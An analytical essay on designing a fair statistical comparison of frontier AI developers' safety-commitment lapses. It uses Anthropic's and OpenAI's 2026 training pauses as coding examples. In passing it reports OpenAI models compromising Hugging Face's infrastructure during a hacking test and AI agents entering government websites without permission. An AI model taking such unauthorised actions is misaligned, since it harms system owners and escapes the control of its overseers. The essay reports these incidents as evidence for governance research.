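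## How to build a fair comparison set of AI developers

Outside auditors may soon give researchers similar evidence about every frontier developer. Researchers would still have to decide which developers to compare, what to count as a lapse and what to count as failure. Each decision could favour a company they already trust, so they should write down all the rules before they look at any developer's evidence. The most suitable design is a small cohort study, like the ones that followed mines and trucking companies.

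### Who goes on the list

Researchers should choose companies by a rule that doesn't depend on reputation. They could include every company that signed a particular set of commitments, such as the 20 that signed the Seoul commitments, or every developer that has trained a model using computing power above a set threshold. If they started with the companies that people worry about, or with those that have received subpoenas, they would again be selecting cases for signs of trouble.

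Companies choose whether to sign, and cautious ones may be more likely to do so. A study of signatories would therefore reveal little about DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, which never signed. A rule based on computing power would include both, but developers often keep that figure secret, so researchers would have to estimate it, least accurately for the most secretive companies. The compute rule still seems better, because a wrong estimate near the cut-off misplaces one or two developers, while a signature rule leaves out a whole group that may behave differently.

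A company should stay in the comparison set even if it later withdraws its promises or merges. Inflection signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and the next year Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. A developer may drop out of the field because it spent too much or too little on precautions, and a study of only the survivors would miss both cases. Researchers can count a company's promises and releases until it stops building frontier models.

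A wide entry rule also lets in companies that could never have failed. Mahoney and Goertz addressed this in 2004 with their "possibility principle," which holds that a case without the outcome is informative only if the outcome could have happened there. They turned it into two rules. A case is relevant if at least one suspected cause of the outcome is present. It is irrelevant if some condition makes the outcome impossible, and the second rule overrides the first. The rules would exclude a surface mine from a study of methane explosions, however many violations it had.

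Wang and colleagues point out that some of the White House signatories largely do not develop models. Including such companies can create a link between lapses and failure where none exists. Suppose 12 developers could have failed, six with lapses and six without, and three fail in each group, so lapses make no difference. Now add ten companies that build no powerful models, have no lapses because their promises rarely apply, and cannot fail. The failure rate among companies without lapses drops from 50% to about 19%, while the rate among those with lapses stays at 50%, so lapses appear to predict failure.

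| | Failed | All | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with lapses | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| Developers without lapses | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| Developers without lapses, plus ten irrelevant companies | 3 | 16 | 19% |

The risk ratio rises from 1 to 2.7, though nobody's behaviour has changed.

If researchers applied the first of Mahoney and Goertz's rules by treating lapses as the suspected cause that makes a developer relevant, developers with clean records could drop out, and the bottom row of the two-by-two table would be empty again. They should decide relevance by something else, such as how capable a developer's models are, and rely on outside tests so that a developer can't leave the study by not testing its own models.

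To decide which developers could have failed, researchers also need a theory of how AI disasters happen, and nobody has tested one against real events. If they exclude developers with weaker models, they assume that weaker models are safe, which may be wrong for a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. They could run the comparison on both a narrow and a wide list of developers and publish both results.

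### Promises that fall due

Researchers should also define lapses before looking for them, given Dawes's warning about open-ended searches. They should choose a denominator at the same time, so that lapse rates account for differences in exposure among developers.

The White House commitments show how much the denominator, the number of releases a company's promises cover, can vary. Wang and colleagues report that the version signed in July 2023 covered models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. In September the White House changed the wording, so the eight companies that signed that month made promises about models more powerful than their own best. Suppose a company releases five models, each more powerful than its last but none more powerful than the leading rival's. Its promises would cover none of them under the July wording and all five under the September wording. If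 two companies each made five such releases, one under each wording, and neither had a recorded breach, the September signer would have kept its promises for five releases, while the July signer would have had none to keep them for.

Counting lapses per release is easier, but developers decide what to call a release, and a developer that ships many small updates would have few lapses per release. Counting per promise has a similar weakness, because forty trivial promises can dilute one serious breach. The best denominator is probably a set of core duties that every developer in the study shares. These could eventually include California's deadlines for reporting critical incidents, though such incidents should be rare.

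Developers can also revise a promise before it falls due, so researchers could judge each model by the version of the developer's framework that was in force when the model's training began. They would need archived copies, since Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification.

A fixed list will miss lapses that nobody foresaw. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI platform, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. A list written in 2024 might well have omitted that kind of lapse. Researchers could record such surprises separately and use them to improve the next list, but adding them to the current count would mean defining a lapse after seeing the record.

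### Equal effort and equal access

Wang and colleagues tried hard to search every company in the same way. For each company and indicator, they sent a search engine the same question, changing only the company's name and the indicator, and then read the sources it returned. They added these to documents they had found by hand. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly because doing so gives companies control over their own scores.

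Even if researchers search equally hard for lapses at every developer, they won't have an equal chance of finding them, because some developers publish far more than others. Excluding press reports removes one source of uneven scrutiny, but researchers then depend on what companies choose to reveal, and few companies disclose that they have broken a promise.

Part of the remedy is to use separate codes for a promise kept, a promise broken, a promise with no evidence either way, and no promise at all. The zeros in the White House study didn't show where evidence was missing. In this invented example, two developers each have 20 promises that fell due.

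| | Developer C | Developer D |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 8 | 16 |
| Broken | 2 | 4 |
| No evidence either way | 10 | 0 |

Developer D broke 20% of its promises. Developer C broke somewhere between 10% and 60%, depending on the ten promises that nobody can check, so we can't tell which is more reliable. If researchers counted only known breaches, C's breach rate would appear to be half of D's. A developer that promised nothing has no breach rate, and entering a zero would make it look perfect.

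Better access would shrink the unknown row, but only if all the developers granted it at once. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic, the company he runs, has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the access of an employee. They will probably find lapses that nobody would otherwise have found. Until evaluators at other developers can look as closely, these findings should be excluded from the comparison. Otherwise, Anthropic will have a longer record of lapses because it was more open.

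### What to use in place of a disaster

No AI developer has yet had a catastrophe that researchers could count. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can grade near misses because its analysts have models of how a plant fails, but nobody has a comparable model of an AI catastrophe.

Researchers could instead look at what developers do when keeping a safety commitment would mean giving up much money, time or competitive position. Most of the lapses on record concern things that were easy to do, such as publishing a document, and people want to know whether a company that neglects these will also break a promise that becomes hard to keep. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

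This outcome still only measures whether developers keep their promises. If careless developers more often broke promises that were expensive to keep, that would support the idea that lapses reveal a disposition, but it would not show that broken promises lead to disasters. The restaurant studies that used one inspection to predict the next had the same limitation. A developer could also keep every expensive promise and still have a disaster that no promise covered.

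The coders who judge conduct at these thresholds should not know the developers' lapse records. A coder who has just read about a company's missed deadlines will tend to see an ambiguous delay as an excuse, while one who admires the company will tend to see it as a sacrifice. Researchers can give coders a summary with the names and dates removed, but there are so few frontier developers that many coders will recognise the company anyway. Researchers can therefore ask coders afterwards which company they thought it was, and check whether those who guessed correctly gave different answers from the rest.

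### Keeping the dates in order

Lapses have to come before the conduct they are supposed to predict. A study of conduct in 2026 and 2027 might count lapses from 2024 and 2025, but it should use only those on record by the end of 2025. If investigators search one developer's files in 2026 and find an old breach, the study should still leave it out, because nobody has searched the other developers' files.

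Splitting the years this way discards evidence from an already short history. Developers also change quickly, and we may learn little from a 2024 lapse about a company that has since replaced its managers and grown several times larger. A shorter gap would keep the records more relevant, but it would make cause and effect harder to separate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause training its own models. A study with a gap of a few weeks would count OpenAI as a developer whose failure was followed by restraint, much as a mine cited for a missing safety plan tends to have fewer injuries the next year. With two separate periods, an incident and the response to it will usually fall in the same one.

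### Anthropic's delay as a coding test

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei says that Anthropic wanted time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. To classify the decision, researchers would have to determine whether it was costly and whether an earlier commitment required it.

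Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on the frontier to projects such as alignment. But Anthropic's current products stay on sale during the delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. A coder can't rule that out without seeing Anthropic's original schedule.

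In a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, an estimate the group considers slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research and development continues during the delay.

Those 2 to 3 days describe the effect on the world and should not be entered as the cost, because a decision can hurt a company badly while changing little outside it. They still bear on the cost indirectly, since a developer whose progress slips by only a few days has lost little ground to its rivals. If a competitor is three months behind, losing six weeks would use up 47% of Anthropic's lead, and losing two and a half days would use up about 3%. Researchers should record the effect in its own column and code the cost as uncertain, with that range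 attached.

The length of a pause is also a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic has said it will try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on better ones. Lifland estimates that this wait, if kept up as AI speeds up its own development, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, because it recurs with every model. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two estimates are broadly compatible, but they come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right.

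The question about earlier commitments is easier. Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as voluntary and unilateral, and says the company had only recently decided to require a higher standard for its next models. A company that adopts a standard at about the same time as it acts on it isn't keeping an earlier promise. Unless the framework in force that November required the delay, researchers should code it as a voluntary precaution rather than a costly promise kept. The delay may still be good evidence about Anthropic. But if researchers credited voluntary restraint at one developer, they would have to check every occasion on which another developer could have shown restraint and didn't, and nobody keeps a list of those.

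Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. A codebook therefore also needs an entry for outside pressure, which coders will often have to leave blank.

### A comparable pause at OpenAI

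OpenAI made a similar decision three months earlier. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing, had critical hacking abilities, and it paused some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks and learn from the results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

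| | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Pretraining of the next model | Reinforcement learning on the latest models, and the largest planned run |
| How long | At least six weeks | Two weeks, with no end date for the largest run |
| Stated reason | A higher standard, no incident | A security incident and signs of a critical ability |
| Earlier commitment | None apparent | Probably, under OpenAI's framework |
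| Code | Voluntary precaution, cost uncertain | Commitment probably kept, cost uncertain |

OpenAI's case fits the design better because its framework already had a threshold for critical hacking abilities. According to a Futurism story that lamplighter (2026) reposted as *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, the framework requires the company to slow development when a model could open unprecedented paths to severe harm. OpenAI paused when it had only preliminary evidence. Later, in its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, it concluded that Astra had met the threshold and so needed stronger safeguards. A strict coder could say that the promise did not yet apply in August and that OpenAI acted early, while a lenient one would count the promise as kept.

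It is also hard to tell how much OpenAI gave up by pausing. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of the work it monitors. Altman still expected to release new models soon, but said the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter, and restraint under that financial pressure is stronger evidence of caution. But the same article relays a suspicion that laboratories could use safety as a cover story for training runs that have gone badly, and outsiders have little way of telling which explanation is true.

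By late September OpenAI had again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had entered government websites without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company then held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI announced this the day before AI executives were due to meet the president. Earlier that month, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Researchers also need pacing to be predictable and verifiable, because nobody can check an ad hoc decision against a promise.

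Both of these cases became known because a company announced that it was stopping. Collecting examples this way selects on the outcome again, this time on good conduct, and misses any developer that reached the same point and continued without saying so. The list has to start from the capability thresholds. Outside testers would first establish which models had critical hacking abilities, and researchers would then find out what each model's developer did.

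### What so few developers can show

Suppose researchers follow eight developers for five years and record no disasters. That makes 40 developer-years. If every developer has the same yearly risk p, and one year's luck doesn't affect the next, the highest risk that is still compatible with this record at the usual 95% level comes from

(1 − p)^40 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 40 = 7.5%

This is the rule of three applied earlier to firms postponing maintenance. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and an exact calculation gives 7.2% instead of 7.5%. A clean record of this length can't rule out a 7.5% yearly risk for each of the eight developers, which would mean a 46% chance of at least one disaster in the coming year. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 disaster-free developer-years, or more than 37 years with eight developers, and the early years would involve far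 weaker models than the later ones.

Conduct at costly thresholds is more common than disaster, but 12 developers are still very few. Say that six have lapses and six don't, and that four developers, all with lapses, break a costly promise. If lapses made no difference, the chance that all four would come from that group is

(6 × 5 × 4 × 3) ÷ (12 × 11 × 10 × 9) = 0.03

The usual two-sided test also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, which doubles the probability from 0.03 to 0.06, just above the 5% level. Five against none gives 0.015, which is significant at that level, but a single exception, making it five against one, raises the probability to 0.08.

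A study this small would usually miss even a large difference. Suppose developers with lapses have a 60% chance of breaking a promise that is costly to keep, and the others have a 20% chance. A study of twelve developers would then find a statistically significant difference only about 8% of the time. Researchers would need roughly 50 developers to have an 80% chance of finding one, which is more than there are at the frontier. Failing to find a significant difference would therefore not be a reason to dismiss lapses as a warning sign.

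These calculations also assume that developers decide independently, which they don't. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. Copying can also weaken standards. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, so one company's retreat can justify another's. Suppose that in the five-against-none result, one developer broke its promise and three others followed because it had. Those four then count as one decision, so the comparison becomes two out of three against none out of six, and the p-value rises from 0.015 to 0.08.

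### Counting promises instead of companies

One way to get more data is to treat each costly promise, or each release, as a separate observation. If each of the 12 developers faces ten costly promises, there are 120 observations. But ten decisions by the same managers are less informative than ten decisions by different companies. Statisticians allow for this with

effective observations = total ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

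where m is the number of decisions per developer and ρ measures how alike one developer's decisions are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical. With ρ at 0.1, the 120 decisions are worth about 63 independent ones. With ρ at 0.5 they are worth about 22, and at 1 they are worth 12, no more than the number of developers.

The theory that small lapses reveal a disposition implies that ρ is high, since a developer with a settled disposition will act much the same way each time. So counting promises adds the least information if the theory is true. It is still useful, because a developer that kept nine out of ten promises is different from one that kept one out of two, but the analysis has to group the promises by developer. Otherwise it would repeat Petran's mistake of treating several inspections of one restaurant as several restaurants.

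Researchers could also use promises to compare a single developer across years. They could check whether a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI was more likely to weaken or break a burdensome promise after a year with many lapses than after a year with few. Lasting differences between companies, such as how much they publish, wouldn't affect the result. For the same reason, this comparison can't show whether some companies are more trustworthy than others, which is usually what an insurer or a government wants to know.

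### Borrowing from other industries

The other remedy is to start with an estimate from other industries and adjust it with the AI data. Suppose researchers conclude from trucking and mining data that lapses probably double the odds of failure, with a 95% range from no effect to a fourfold increase. They then find that four of six AI developers with lapses broke a promise that was costly to keep, compared with one of six without. The odds ratio in these data alone is 10, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 150. Weighting the two estimates by their precision, a rough method when numbers are this small, gives the first row of this table.

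| Range borrowed from other industries | Combined odds ratio | 95% range | Weight of the AI data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 to 4.3 | 6% |
| 0.5 to 8 | 2.8 | 0.8 to 9.6 | 20% |

The first row appears to show that lapses matter, but 94% of the weight comes from other industries. The second row uses the same central guess with a wider range, and the combined result no longer rules out the possibility that lapses make no difference.

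The wider range is easier to defend because results differed so much between trucking companies, restaurants and financial advisers, and nobody knows which of these an AI developer most resembles. Most of the figures may also understate the link at developers that until recently had no inspectors to act on their lapses.

Even if a ratio from another industry also holds for AI developers, researchers can't use it alone to estimate how large the risk is. They would also need the base rate of disasters among AI developers, which they can't infer from the rate of meltdowns per reactor-year.
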